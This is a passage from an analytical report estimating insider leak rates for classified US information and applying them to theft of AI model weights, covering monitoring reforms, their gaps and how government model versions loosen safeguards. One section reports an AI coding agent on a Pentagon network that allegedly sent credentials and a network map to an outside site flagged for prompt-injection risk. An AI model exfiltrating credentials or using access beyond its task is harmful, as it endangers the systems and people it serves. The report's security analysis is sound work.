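Secrets can also get out through espionage. Herbig's study, cited earlier for Manning's case, covers 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences from 1947 to 2015, of whom 67 began in 1990 or later. She drew the cases from public sources. Besides people convicted of espionage, she included people who attempted it or admitted intending it, people who defected or killed themselves before a trial could finish, and people who pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, such as mishandling documents. Some of the offences, such as breaking export controls or stealing trade secrets,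 need not involve classified material.

Of the 67, 29 (43 percent) held no clearance when they started, so dividing all 67 by the cleared population would be a mistake. The 29 included a pizza parlor clerk and a taekwondo instructor. In the whole study, 62 people started without a clearance. Of these, 21 had an accomplice with access, 16 passed unclassified information, and 10 relied on their memory of secrets they once had access to.

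That leaves 37 people known to have held a clearance when they began. The denominator is based on an assumed 3.2 million cleared people a year through 2009, in line with the 1993 estimate, and on official counts after that. It totals about 93 million person-years for 1990–2015, which gives a rate of about 40 per 100 million person-years, with an interval of 28 to 55 (own arithmetic). The interval accounts only for chance, not for error in the assumed number of cleared people before 2010.

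Of these 37 offenders, 26 held top secret clearances and 11 held secret ones. Only about a third of cleared people have top secret clearances, so they were roughly five times as likely as people with lower clearances to become known offenders (own arithmetic). The difference could reflect better access, more valuable material or closer scrutiny. Whatever the reason, it is further evidence against applying one rate to everyone with a clearance.

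Three-quarters of the 67 people in the study passed information, and the authorities intercepted the rest before they could. The success rate for spying in general is probably higher, because the study leaves out spies who were never caught, nearly all of whom presumably succeeded.

Money was the most common motive in this group, playing a part in 28 percent of cases, followed by divided loyalties at 22 percent. Disgruntlement and the wish to please someone were slightly less common. None of the four mass disclosers seems to have acted for money, so anyone who worried only about people like them would overlook insiders who sell information. Still, 68 percent of the recent offenders received no payment.

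Leakers are a small share of Herbig's cases. Classic espionage for foreign governments made up 78 percent of the cases since 1990, down from 95 percent in the 1980s. She gives case studies of eight leakers: Shamai Leibowitz, Stephen Jin-Woo Kim, John Kiriakou, Donald Sachtleben, Matthew Diaz, Lawrence Franklin, Manning and Snowden. Only Manning and Snowden made mass disclosures. She also lists Kiriakou among offenders without a clearance, because he disclosed what he remembered from his earlier work. A former employee could not leak a model's weights this way, because they are too large to memorize.

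### Leak referrals to the Justice Department

The broadest count of leaks comes from intelligence agencies, which notify the Justice Department when they believe someone has disclosed classified information without authorization. Officials call these notices crimes reports, or referrals. Attorney General Janet Reno said in 2000 that the department received about 50 a year concerning leaks to the media, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

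The Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported that agencies made an average of 39 leak referrals a year from 2009 to 2016, then 120 in 2017 and 88 in 2018. The Intercept (2021) obtained a count of 71 for 2019. Mallory (2023), an information specialist at the Justice Department, told the federation in a letter that the total for 2020 was 55. The Intercept had reported the same number for only the first three quarters of 2020. The two counts can both be right if agencies made no referrals in the last quarter.

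The referrals for 2010–2020 total 605 over about 49 million person-years. That is roughly 1,200 per 100 million person-years, about 180 times the rate of mass disclosures. For 2017 alone, the ratio is about 450 (own arithmetic).

Referrals are a poor way to count leakers, however, because one insider can prompt several referrals and one referral can cover several insiders. The Intercept's *CIA Drove Spike in Media Leak Investigation Requests Under Trump* (2021), which analysed records of individual referrals, has examples of both. The NSA made two referrals on the day the Guardian published its first Snowden story, and several CIA referrals seem to match the dates on which WikiLeaks published Schulte's material. The Drug Enforcement Administration, by contrast, made a single referral over a USA Today article that drew on more than a dozen current and former officials.

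The 2017 peak partly reflects leaks on which the CIA had opened files in earlier years. The CIA made 75 of that year's 120 referrals, but it had opened its own file on the leak in the same year for only 41 percent of them, compared with 93 percent over the previous ten years. Removing the older files would leave about 76 referrals for 2017, still nearly twice the earlier average (own arithmetic). David Laufman, who supervised the Justice Department's media leak investigations until early 2018, told The Intercept that White House pressure had brought a surge of referrals, with a higher share of weak ones.

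Some of the leakers may not belong in the denominator either. In 64 percent of referrals, the information originated at the CIA, but the leakers did not necessarily work there. A former CIA official recalled that colleagues broadly agreed that many leaks came from the House Intelligence Committee. Members of Congress can see classified material because of their office and do not need a clearance.

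Agencies do not refer leaks that they consider accidental or insignificant, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and a senior Pentagon official told The Intercept that the military prefers to handle leaks through its own justice system. The federation's *Hundreds of Classified Leaks Under Review by IC Inspector General* reports that in 2012 the inspector general for the intelligence agencies was reviewing 375 files on unauthorized disclosures. Most were closed cases that prosecutors could not pursue. Agencies had made only 183 referrals from 2005 to 2009.

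Those 183 referrals led to 26 investigations, which identified 14 suspects. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Justice Department told Congress that most referrals lacked the information needed to open a case, most often the identities of everyone with authorized access to the leaked material. Without that information, no one can calculate a leak rate for a particular document or network. An AI company should be able to keep a more complete record of who has access to its weights, because far fewer people need to copy them than typically read an intelligence report.

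Better data on leakers should exist. Since December 2019, federal law has required twice-yearly reports on leak referrals, according to the U.S. Code's *Semiannual reports on investigations of unauthorized disclosures of classified information* (2019). The reports must include whether the Justice Department substantiated each leak and could attribute it to anyone. They must be unclassified, though they can have a classified annex. A count of confirmed leaks with known sources would be much more useful than the referral totals. According to Gosztola, even the number of referrals under the current administration is unknown.

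### Which rate suits model weights

| What counts as a leak | Events | Years | Person-years (millions) | Rate per 100 million | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass disclosure, whole cleared population | 4 | 2010–2023 | 60 | 7 | 2 to 17 |
| Mass disclosure, people in access | 4 | 2010–2023 | 42 | 10 | 3 to 24 |
| Mass disclosure, people cleared for top secret | 4 | 2010–2023 | 19.5 | 21 | 6 to 53 |
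| Prosecution for leaking | 16 | 2009–2020 | 54 | 30 | 17 to 48 |
| Known espionage-related offence by a cleared person | 37 | 1990–2015 | 93 | 40 | 28 to 55 |
| Leak referral | 605 | 2010–2020 | 49 | 1,200 | Not calculated, because referrals are not independent |

All the rates and intervals are this report's own calculations. Even if every leak had produced ten referrals, the referral rate would still be nearly 20 times the rate of mass disclosures. People evidently leak secrets to reporters often but very rarely leak whole archives.

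The mass disclosure rate is the closest match for the risk that a stolen model becomes available for anyone to download. The referral rate would greatly exaggerate that risk, because much of what it measures involves no copying. An official can tell a reporter what a document says, but leaking a model requires removing the entire file. Herbig's count of offenders is a better guide to the separate danger of theft on behalf of a foreign state. Across the whole cleared population, the rate of these offenders is about six times the mass disclosure rate, even though it includes only people whose cases became public. Adding the two rates would count Manning and Snowden twice.

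### The choice of years

The period from 2010 to 2023 begins and ends with a famous leak, which inflates the rate. One way to correct for this is to count the gaps between disclosures. There were three gaps between April 2010 and the spring of 2023, over about 58 million person-years of cleared people, which gives a rate of about 5 per 100 million person-years. Extending the period to the end of 2026 without a fifth case gives about the same rate. Starting in 1993, with 3.2 million cleared people a year and no comparable leak before Manning, lowers it to about 3.5 (own arithmetic).

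Going back that far includes years when classified archives were hard to copy, and those years are weak evidence of how often people will copy them now. Daniel Ellsberg and Anthony Russo had to photocopy thousands of pages and physically transport them before newspapers could publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971. An insider with a networked computer can copy far more in an afternoon. A rate of 5 to 7 is therefore more reasonable than 3.5.

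Leak rates may not be constant, since the number of American spies exposed has varied widely between decades. Sims (2015), in *Unauthorized Disclosure*, quotes a count of spies arrested or otherwise exposed: 5 in the 1950s, 13 in the 1960s, 13 in the 1970s, 56 in the 1980s and 29 in the 1990s. Sims describes disclosures as increasing since the 1980s, but these figures fall by almost half after that decade. An estimate based on the 1970s would have been about 13 exposures for the 1980s, and at that rate chance alone would almost never produce 56. The Poisson range of 2 to 17 assumes a steady underlying rate, so it is too narrow for predicting the next ten years.

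### Winner, Martin and Rahman

The count of four also depends on what counts as a large body of material. Reality Winner, a former NSA contractor, leaked an NSA document about Russian attempts to hack US election systems. She received a 63-month sentence, according to Splinter's *Leaks of Classified Information Have Apparently Spiked Under Trump*. Her case attracted a great deal of attention, but it isn't a mass disclosure because she leaked only one document.

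Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, took home an enormous quantity of classified material over about two decades. Prosecutors charged him with keeping it, not with giving it to anyone, so he was a hoarder in the sense used earlier. He should be counted among people who removed large amounts of data, but not among those who made mass disclosures. Both counts matter for model weights.

In 2024, Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst, leaked documents about Israel's preparations for a strike on Iran, and they soon appeared online. His leak was small and falls just outside the period.

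Including all three borderline cases and extending the period through 2024 gives seven cases in about 66 million person-years, or 11 per 100 million, with an interval of 4 to 22. Teixeira, who is in the original count, is also borderline because he posted hundreds of documents, while the other three people in that count took far more. Removing him from the original count lowers its rate to 5 per 100 million, with an interval of 1 to 15 (own arithmetic). These decisions change the estimate by about a factor of two, much less than the choice between counting mass disclosures and counting referrals.

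### Leaks that nobody has detected

The count of mass disclosures could be too low if someone published stolen files and investigators never established whether an insider had taken them.

Espionage can stay hidden for decades. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, and she went on to work for several US agencies. The FBI learned about her in 2002 from Ana Montes, a spy Velazquez had recruited, and the public found out only in 2013, as Herbig recounts. Herbig added 36 people to her database between 2008 and 2015, and some of them had begun spying long before. The count of 37 cleared offenders since 1990 will probably keep growing as more old cases are discovered, so the rate of 40 per 100 million is best read as a minimum.

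## Whether vetting and monitoring have lowered the rate

The rate of about 7 mass disclosures per 100 million person-years is an average over fourteen years in which the government kept tightening its security. If the reforms worked, the average overstates today's risk. But three of the four disclosures took place after the first and broadest reform, so the average already reflects part of any effect the reforms had.

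### What changed after each leak

Manning's leak led to the broadest reform. In October 2011 President Obama signed an order covering every agency that operates or accesses a classified computer network and everyone who uses one, including contractors. *Executive Order 13587* (Federal Register, 2011) requires each agency to put a senior official in charge of protecting classified information, run a program to detect and prevent insider threats, and report every year on its own compliance. The order also created an Insider Threat Task Force, led by the attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence, which had a year to write minimum standards for the whole executive branch. The task force can assess agencies' programs independently but must consult an agency's head before examining its facilities or systems.

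By the time Obama signed the order, agencies had begun to address the weakness that Manning exploited by reducing the number of people allowed to use removable media, according to the White House's *Safeguarding the U.S. Government's Classified Information and Networks* (2011). They were also working to track what each person opened and to limit access to what each person's role required. Auditing across the classified networks was still at the planning stage.

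The minimum standards, issued in November 2012, required agencies to monitor what people did on classified networks. Directive 504 of the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSSD 504) added the technical rules in 2014. User-activity monitoring, the directive's term, records what a particular person does on a particular device, including keystrokes, screen images, messages and copied files. Software checks the record against fixed rules or the person's usual behaviour and alerts an analyst when something looks wrong.

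After Edward Snowden's leaks, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, announced a two-person rule for systems administrators. Under the rule, an administrator needs a second person's approval to move sensitive data, so a thief needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. In 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency had only partly carried out its post-Snowden controls.

Investigators used to re-examine people with top secret clearances about every five years and those with secret clearances about every ten. Under continuous vetting, automated systems now check criminal, financial and other records for as long as someone holds a clearance. The Defense Department had enrolled all its cleared personnel by late 2021.

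There was a good reason to stop waiting five or ten years between investigations. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) studied 83 people arrested after November 1985 and convicted of removing Defense Department material. Most had been taking material for less than two years, so many could have started and finished between investigations. But records may not contain the right signs. Of the official grounds for denying a clearance, the offenders' behaviour most often matched foreign ties, personal conduct and mishandling of protected information. Money problems, alcohol and drugs were among the least common matches. Money was still the most common motive, perhaps because people who want money aren't always in debt. The study relied on public sources, which may also have missed some private debts.

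The Pentagon tightened its rules again in 2023, after the Teixeira leak, to control secure rooms and top secret documents more closely. Secure facilities must also monitor continuously for unauthorized wireless devices, according to Bastille's *DIA Insider Threat Analyst Arrested for Classified Information Leak Attempt* (2025). Bastille, which sells equipment for this purpose, estimates that fewer than 15 percent of secure government facilities have such systems, but it gives no source, so the estimate is weak evidence.

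### Which controls were in force at the next leak

The table shows which measures were in force when each person started copying or sharing material. It uses the House committee's disputed date for Snowden.

| Measure | In force from | Snowden, 2012 | Schulte, 2016 | Teixeira, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on removable media | By 2011 | Yes | Not effectively on his network | Yes |
| Executive Order 13587 | 2011 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
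| Minimum standards for insider threat programs | 2012 | No | Yes | Yes |
| NSA two-person rule | 2013 | No | At the NSA only | At the NSA only |
| User-activity monitoring under CNSSD 504 | 2014 | No | Yes, but nobody monitored his network | Yes |
| Continuous vetting of all cleared defense personnel | 2021 | No | No | Yes |
| Pentagon changes after Teixeira | 2023 | No | No | No |

Snowden started copying documents nine months after Obama signed the order and four months before the minimum standards came out. Limits on removable media also did little to stop someone whose job was to move files in bulk.

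The government-wide monitoring directive was two years old at the time of Schulte's theft in 2016, but the CIA did not monitor the network he used, which was one of the government's most sensitive systems. The Government Accountability Office had found similar gaps in 2015, when it reviewed six parts of the Defense Department. Only three had established what normal activity looked like on their networks, a baseline that monitoring software needs to detect abnormal activity.

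Teixeira is the only one of the three who leaked after the main controls had matured. He ran hundreds of searches unrelated to his job, which user-activity monitoring should detect. His supervisors noticed some of his behaviour but warned him instead of reporting him properly. Better software would not have fixed that, because someone must still be willing to act on its alerts.

The CIA analyst Asif Rahman received a 37-month sentence for his October 2024 leak, according to MCAC's *Former CIA Analyst Sentenced to Over Three Years in Prison* (2025). The leak came after the changes of 2023, but it is a poor test of the Pentagon's new rules because the CIA is not part of the Pentagon.

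### Why rare offenders are hard to detect

Suppose 100 people in a cleared population of 4 million are leakers, and a monitor is right 99 percent of the time about leakers and innocent people alike. It flags 99 of the leakers. It also flags 1 percent of the other 3,999,900 people, or about 40,000. Only one flagged person in 405 is a leaker (own arithmetic).

The monitor does make the search about 100 times easier than it was when one person in 40,000 was a leaker. But for half the people it flags to be leakers, it could wrongly flag only one innocent person in 40,000. The assumption of 100 leakers is also high if the aim is to catch mass disclosers like Snowden. At the rate estimated earlier, 4 million cleared people would produce 0.28 mass disclosures a year. If the monitor judged everyone once a year, it would raise more than 140,000 false alarms for each mass discloser it caught (own arithmetic).

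Whether an agency can keep up with its alerts depends on how long each one takes to resolve. If each took an hour, about 22 full-time analysts could work through 40,000 in a year. If each required a month-long investigation, the work would occupy more than 3,300 people (own arithmetic). But an hour may be too short to tell a thief from an employee with an unusual task, as when a colleague questioned Snowden and accepted his answer.

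Combining several signals reduces false alarms if the signals are independent. If a second monitor is equally accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, the two would jointly flag 98 leakers and about 400 innocent people (own arithmetic). But real monitors often make the same mistakes. For example, an administrator who moves a large archive at an unusual hour for a legitimate reason may trigger one alert for the volume of data and another for the time.

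INSA's *Recommendations when Using AI in Insider Risk Management* (2025), from an association of intelligence contractors and officials, describes AI as a way to reduce the noise that fixed rules generate. It also warns that AI can misread behaviour, that false positives carry reputational and legal risks, and that a sophisticated insider may disguise his activity. INSA recommends that human analysts check the results, so it still matters how many alerts they can handle.

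Warning signs in a person's behaviour have the same weakness. Of the 83 offenders whom Jaros and colleagues studied, 65 had shown at least one sign from a list used in threat assessment, and in 32 cases other people had noticed something concerning. But the study has no comparison group of employees who stole nothing. If one in ten innocent clearance holders showed at least one of those signs, that would be 400,000 people in a cleared population of 4 million (own arithmetic).

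Telling someone about the theft is probably a much more specific sign. Nearly a quarter of the offenders talked about what they were doing to someone who was neither an accomplice nor a handler. Innocent people seldom say they are stealing secrets, so a report of such a conversation is far stronger evidence than an unusual download. Manning confided in a hacker, who turned her in.

False alarms are also easier to manage in a small group. A monitor that wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent people would raise about one false alarm among 100 engineers with copy access to a model's weights. Most alerts would still be false, but the company could investigate each one thoroughly.

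### Nathan Laatsch

In May 2025 the FBI arrested Nathan Laatsch, a suspected insider threat who was himself an IT specialist in the insider threat division of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. According to the FBI affidavit quoted by Bastille, his duties included enabling user-activity monitoring on people with access to DIA systems, some of whom were under investigation.

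The case began with an email offering classified documents to a friendly foreign government. The FBI opened its operation in March 2025 after receiving a tip about the offer, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Government Employee Arrested for Attempting to Provide Classified Information* (2025). A former CIA officer writing on ClearanceJobs, a careers site for people with clearances, states that the foreign government had alerted the United States, and cites The Washington Post in identifying the country as Germany.

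Laatsch had attached photographs of two government identity cards to prove his offer was genuine. He had covered his name and face, but investigators identified him from other details on one of the cards, according to ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government* (2026). An FBI agent then posed as a representative of the foreign government. Laatsch, who wanted citizenship of that country, copied classified documents by hand at his desk and hid the notes in his socks. On May 1 he left a thumb drive with nine typed documents in a park in Arlington, Virginia. The FBI arrested him on May 29, after a second delivery.

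He pleaded guilty in August 2026, and a judge will sentence him in January 2027. He faces up to life in prison.

The DIA's own monitoring does not appear to have started the case against Laatsch. The agency had video of him taking notes, but ALXnow dates that footage from mid-April, after the FBI had begun its investigation, and ClearanceJobs notes that someone may have installed the cameras specifically to watch him. Laatsch had told the undercover agent that colleagues could hardly open a case on him in secret, because "my permissions to see that would need to be changed and I'd notice". He was wrong about the FBI, which was investigating him from outside the agency. If one team runs all of an organization's monitoring, someone else therefore needs to monitor that team.

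The case also suggests that monitoring had some effect. Even if it did not catch Laatsch, it may have limited him to what he could copy by hand. He knew the system well and chose pen and paper, and a typical document took him 40 to 60 minutes. At 50 minutes each, the 1.5 million documents that the House committee attributed to Snowden would have taken more than 600 years of full-time work (own arithmetic).

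Other recent offenders used phones, which computer monitoring doesn't record either. Korbein Schultz, an Army intelligence analyst, was sentenced to 84 months in prison for conspiring to pass defense information to someone he thought had ties to the Chinese government, according to MCAC's *Former U.S. Army Intelligence Analyst Sentenced for Selling Sensitive Military Information*. Bastille reports that he used a smartphone to send 92 documents. Michael Schena, a State Department officer, took between $13,000 and $37,000 for classified documents and was sentenced to four years, according to the Associated Press' *Virginia man gets 4 years for sending national defense information* (2025). Bastille reports that prosecutors alleged he had photographed the documents with a covert iPhone.

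A thief could not copy terabytes of model weights by hand or photograph them, and would have to copy them electronically. The monitoring rules address this kind of theft most directly. Jaros and colleagues found in 2019 that monitoring let the Defense Department observe the electronic movement of its material, but that protection against carrying material out of the building seemed insufficient. In 1985, a commission had recommended that guards be able to search bags at every Defense Department installation. The department never adopted the idea, presumably because more than 25,000 people pass through the Pentagon alone each day.

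That second gap still matters for weights, because an engineer who copies them to a drive can carry it out in a bag. The hoarder Harold Martin allegedly removed 50 terabytes of material, on paper and in digital form. One former employee told reporters that "Disneyland has more physical security checks than we had".

### The AI agent on a Pentagon network

On October 29, 2026, WIRED reported that an employee of the contractor Accenture had connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, to a Defense Department system. The contractor gave the agent login credentials to write code and set up cloud servers. This gave it administrative access and let it avoid normal login security checks, according to The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* (2026). The agent ran for two months before anyone identified it.

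WIRED's unnamed sources said the agent appeared to have sent the contractor's credentials, passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had flagged the site as high-risk because of a flaw that could let attackers insert instructions into a coding agent and steal credentials. There is no public evidence that anyone exploited the flaw in this case, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026). Accenture said an independent investigation had found no merit in the allegations, but it did not name the investigators or make clear whether it denied that the connection took place. The Pentagon would not comment on the status of its systems.

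The headline of *It's 100 percent a national security threat* (Collins, 2026) refers to the Pentagon's "secure network", which could mislead readers. The system, which several intelligence agencies used, held controlled unclassified information and ran on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network, which connects to the internet. WIRED found no indication that hackers had entered a classified system.

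If the reported facts are accurate, this was negligence and not a leak of the kind counted earlier, so it does not add to the rate of mass disclosures. But user-activity monitoring assumes that the activity on an account comes from its owner, and here the agent worked under the contractor's identity. Monitoring for disgruntled employees would have found nothing, since the contractor reportedly only wanted to automate some work.

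This could not happen in the same way on SIPRNet or JWICS, because the agent needed the internet and those networks are isolated from it. But developers often test software on NIPRNet before moving it to classified networks. Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, told WIRED that code could behave normally on NIPRNet and then do something malicious on a classified network, though this is not known to have happened.

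### Whether the rate has fallen

Mass disclosures are too rare for a simple before-and-after comparison to show much about whether the 2011 order lowered their rate. Manning's is the only one before the order, and three followed it in the next fifteen years. The yearly rate fell by about two-thirds after the order if the count begins in January 2010, but nearly quadrupled if it begins in 1993 (own arithmetic).

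The timing of reforms makes the comparison even less reliable. Governments tighten security after a spectacular leak, so a short period before any reform nearly always contains one. The next few years will probably look better even if the reform achieves nothing.

Collecting enough data to show whether a reform had worked would take a very long time. If a reform halved a rate of 0.28 mass disclosures a year, analysts would need about 54 disclosures, 36 before the reform and 18 after, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement with a standard one-sided test at the 5 percent level. That would take about 130 years on each side of the reform. The absence of mass disclosures since Teixeira's exposure in the spring of 2023 is also weak evidence of improvement. Even if the rate had not changed, the chance of three and a half years without one would be more than one in three. The gap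 would have to last nearly eleven years, until about the end of 2033, before that chance dropped to 5 percent (own arithmetic).

There are enough leak referrals to test whether vetting and monitoring have lowered the leak rate, but a fall in referrals could mean that agencies had become less eager to report leaks.

So the numbers are compatible with two different accounts. Defenders of the controls can argue that their successes are invisible, because no news story reports a blocked USB port or an employee who decides against copying an archive because he thinks he would be caught. This is surely true of some cases, but it's less convincing for insiders caught in the act, because the Justice Department tends to announce those arrests. The most relevant recent arrest, Laatsch's, is credited to a tip about his email. The government may have better evidence than the public, since the 2011 order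 requires an annual report to the president on successes and shortcomings in protecting classified networks.

Agencies restricted removable media after Manning used CDs, the NSA adopted a two-person rule after an administrator stole its files, and the Pentagon tightened control of secure rooms after Teixeira carried papers out of one. Each time, the next offender worked at a different agency or used a different method. Sceptics can argue from this that each reform addresses only the previous case, but that is unfair to the 2011 order, which was broad enough to cover nearly everything that followed. Schulte's theft is better evidence that the rules had not yet been applied to his network than that they were aimed at the wrong threat.

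The best public evidence of improvement is that the leaks have become smaller. Manning, Snowden and Schulte all copied material electronically in bulk by 2016, while the later offenders described here took hundreds of documents at most. If bulk thefts were equally likely in every year from 2010 to 2026, the chance that all three would fall in the first seven years is about 7 percent (own arithmetic). That is suggestive, but weaker than it looks, because the cutoff was chosen after seeing the data. There may also have been a bulk theft since 2016 that nobody has discovered.

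On this evidence, monitoring has probably made bulk electronic copying harder on the networks that have it, but done much less to stop insiders who take a few documents. That is mildly reassuring for model weights, which an insider would have to copy in bulk. It doesn't justify lowering the rate of 7 per 100 million by much, though. Most of the years used to calculate that rate came after the 2011 order, so lowering it further for the same reforms would partly count them twice.

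Agencies could learn more by testing their controls than by waiting for leaks. A security team could ask trusted employees to try to remove harmless files of realistic size, without warning the analysts who watch for theft, and record how many attempts succeed. A hundred attempts would give a usable estimate of how often the controls stop a thief, but would not show how many people they deter from trying.

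## Which government models refuse less, and who can copy their weights

To apply the leak rate to AI models, we need to know whether the government's versions refuse less and how many people could copy them. AI companies have loosened many restrictions for the Pentagon, but most of the publicly known changes are to contracts and filters, which a stolen weight file would not include. About two million people now use the Pentagon's main AI platform, but very few of them can have access to the weights.

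### Where a company can loosen a model

A company that wants its model to answer more requests can switch off filters, train the model further, or rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model with each request. Only further training changes the weights. Copying the weights does not copy a looser system prompt, though a thief could write a new one in an afternoon.

The Pentagon has concentrated on contract terms, which do not by themselves change a model's weights. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed his department to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court issued the order in a lawsuit Anthropic brought after the government banned its products. OpenAI, xAI, Google, Nvidia,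 Microsoft and Amazon have all accepted such terms, according to Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026).

### What each company has changed

Google made the broadest known concession on safeguards. In April 2026, it agreed to let the Pentagon use the Gemini models on classified networks and to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, which relied on reporting by The Information. OpenAI, by contrast, says it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards.

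Accounts differ on what Google must do, and the difference affects what a thief would get. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind scientist who opposed the deal, described Google's duty as a commitment to modify safety filters. If Google does only that, a thief would gain nothing extra. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, gave Nolan a broader reading, in which Google must remove any technical safeguard within the models that stops the government from doing something lawful. If Gemini's training caused a refusal, relaxing a filter would not help, and Google might have to retrain the model. Neither man claimed that Google had retrained it.

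OpenAI describes nearly the opposite arrangement. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it promises not to supply "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. It also says that it runs the surrounding safety software itself, including classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers. The promise covers the weights as well as the filters, which makes it the most relevant public commitment by any of these companies. But a model can have safety training and still refuse less than the public version, so OpenAI has not ruled out a version trained to be more forthcoming on military subjects.

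There are other reasons to be cautious about OpenAI's promise. Bullock noted that the company had published only a small part of its contract and that other parts might undermine its assurances. The statement also dates from February and March 2026, before the wider round of Pentagon agreements in May. OpenAI had already lifted many of its usual restrictions on use for GenAI.mil, the unclassified platform, while keeping some safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, which cites Reuters. Google and xAI struck similar deals.

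Much less is known about xAI. Nolan reports that it accepted "all lawful use" but gives no details of its filters or training. The government version of its Grok model could have weights trained to refuse less, looser filters, or neither.

Anthropic's Claude Gov is the best documented of the four. Anthropic makes these models specifically for national security customers, and the Pentagon has used them since March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the commercial version of Claude includes software that detects harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. The equivalent software for Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt. It cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, and the company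 has no technical means of enforcing the limits that remained. Claude Gov's live safeguards are therefore weaker than those OpenAI describes, although Anthropic held out longest over contract terms.

In 2025, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that Claude refused some of their prompts. According to the court, this happened because the CDC was using the general commercial model and not a specially tailored Claude Gov model, which implies that Claude Gov would have answered at least some of them. The difference could come from training or from filters, because the commercial service has filters that can block responses and Claude Gov does not. Still, Anthropic makes Claude Gov as a separate set of models, so its weights probably differ from the commercial model's. Claude Gov is the most likely example of a model that would still be more permissive after a theft.

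The table shows what the companies are known to have changed.

| Model | Contract | Filters and monitoring | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | Any lawful purpose | Google must adjust them on request | No reported change |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | All lawful purposes, with stated limits | OpenAI runs its own | Safety-trained, according to OpenAI |
| xAI's Grok | All lawful use | Unknown | Unknown |
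| Anthropic's Claude Gov | Two bans remained | Records risk scores, cannot block | Separate models, probably looser |

### The dispute over Claude

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over contract terms began in the autumn of 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government then declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

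The California court ruled in August 2026 that the designation under one law was illegal, but in September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation under the other law. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

In the appeals ruling, the majority concluded that what Anthropic had trained into Claude could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov once it was deployed.

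The government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). That agency was probably the CDC, in which case the refusals came from the commercial model and are poor evidence about Claude Gov. Even so, the Pentagon feared that Claude would refuse during active operations. That fear would be hard to explain if Claude Gov did whatever its user wanted.

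### GenAI.mil's users

The largest numbers in arguments about insider risk come from GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon launched in December 2025 for more than 3 million military members, civilian employees and contractors. The table combines figures from *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026), *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (MeriTalk), *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026), *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* (ExecutiveGov), and *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026).

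| Date | Users | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80,000 | Users at launch |
| February 2026 | Over 1 million | Unique users since launch |
| June 2026 | 1.5 million | "Daily" users |
| Early July 2026 | Almost 1.7 million | Total users |
| End of August 2026 | Over 1.7 million | Unique users since launch |
| September 2026 | Over 2 million | Users in one week |

The June figure is probably a total that Constantin mislabelled as daily users. If 1.5 million people had used the platform every day, they would have been nearly nine-tenths of everyone who had ever opened it by early July (own arithmetic). The September figure is also odd, because it exceeds the total number of users since launch reported about three weeks earlier. The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, so many new users may have joined, or officials may have changed how they count users.

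Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that all three models on the platform run at Impact Level 5. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, gives levels 6 and 7, but also quotes Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying that officials were "looking at GenAI.mil going to higher classification levels". He would probably not have said this if the platform already ran at those levels. Edwards may have confused the platform with the separate agreements for classified networks.

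ChatGPT on GenAI.mil offers chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot that a user sets up for a particular job, such as filling in travel forms. Stanley counted more than 100,000 custom AI agents on the platform. These don't need their own copies of the weights, because a custom version normally consists of instructions and reference files, and one model can serve all of them. An official told Vincent that he couldn't build agents there, but he probably meant agents that work inside other software, because he also complained that he couldn't have the platform in his inbox.

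GenAI.mil's growth from 80,000 users to 2 million may have required more computing power and a few more administrators, but it need not have given any of the new users access that would let them copy the model weights.

### Who can reach the weight files

Who can copy a model's weights depends on where the model runs and who maintains the machines. Vincent reports that the Pentagon's suppliers, deployment methods and security levels vary between workspaces, so there is no single answer for the whole department.

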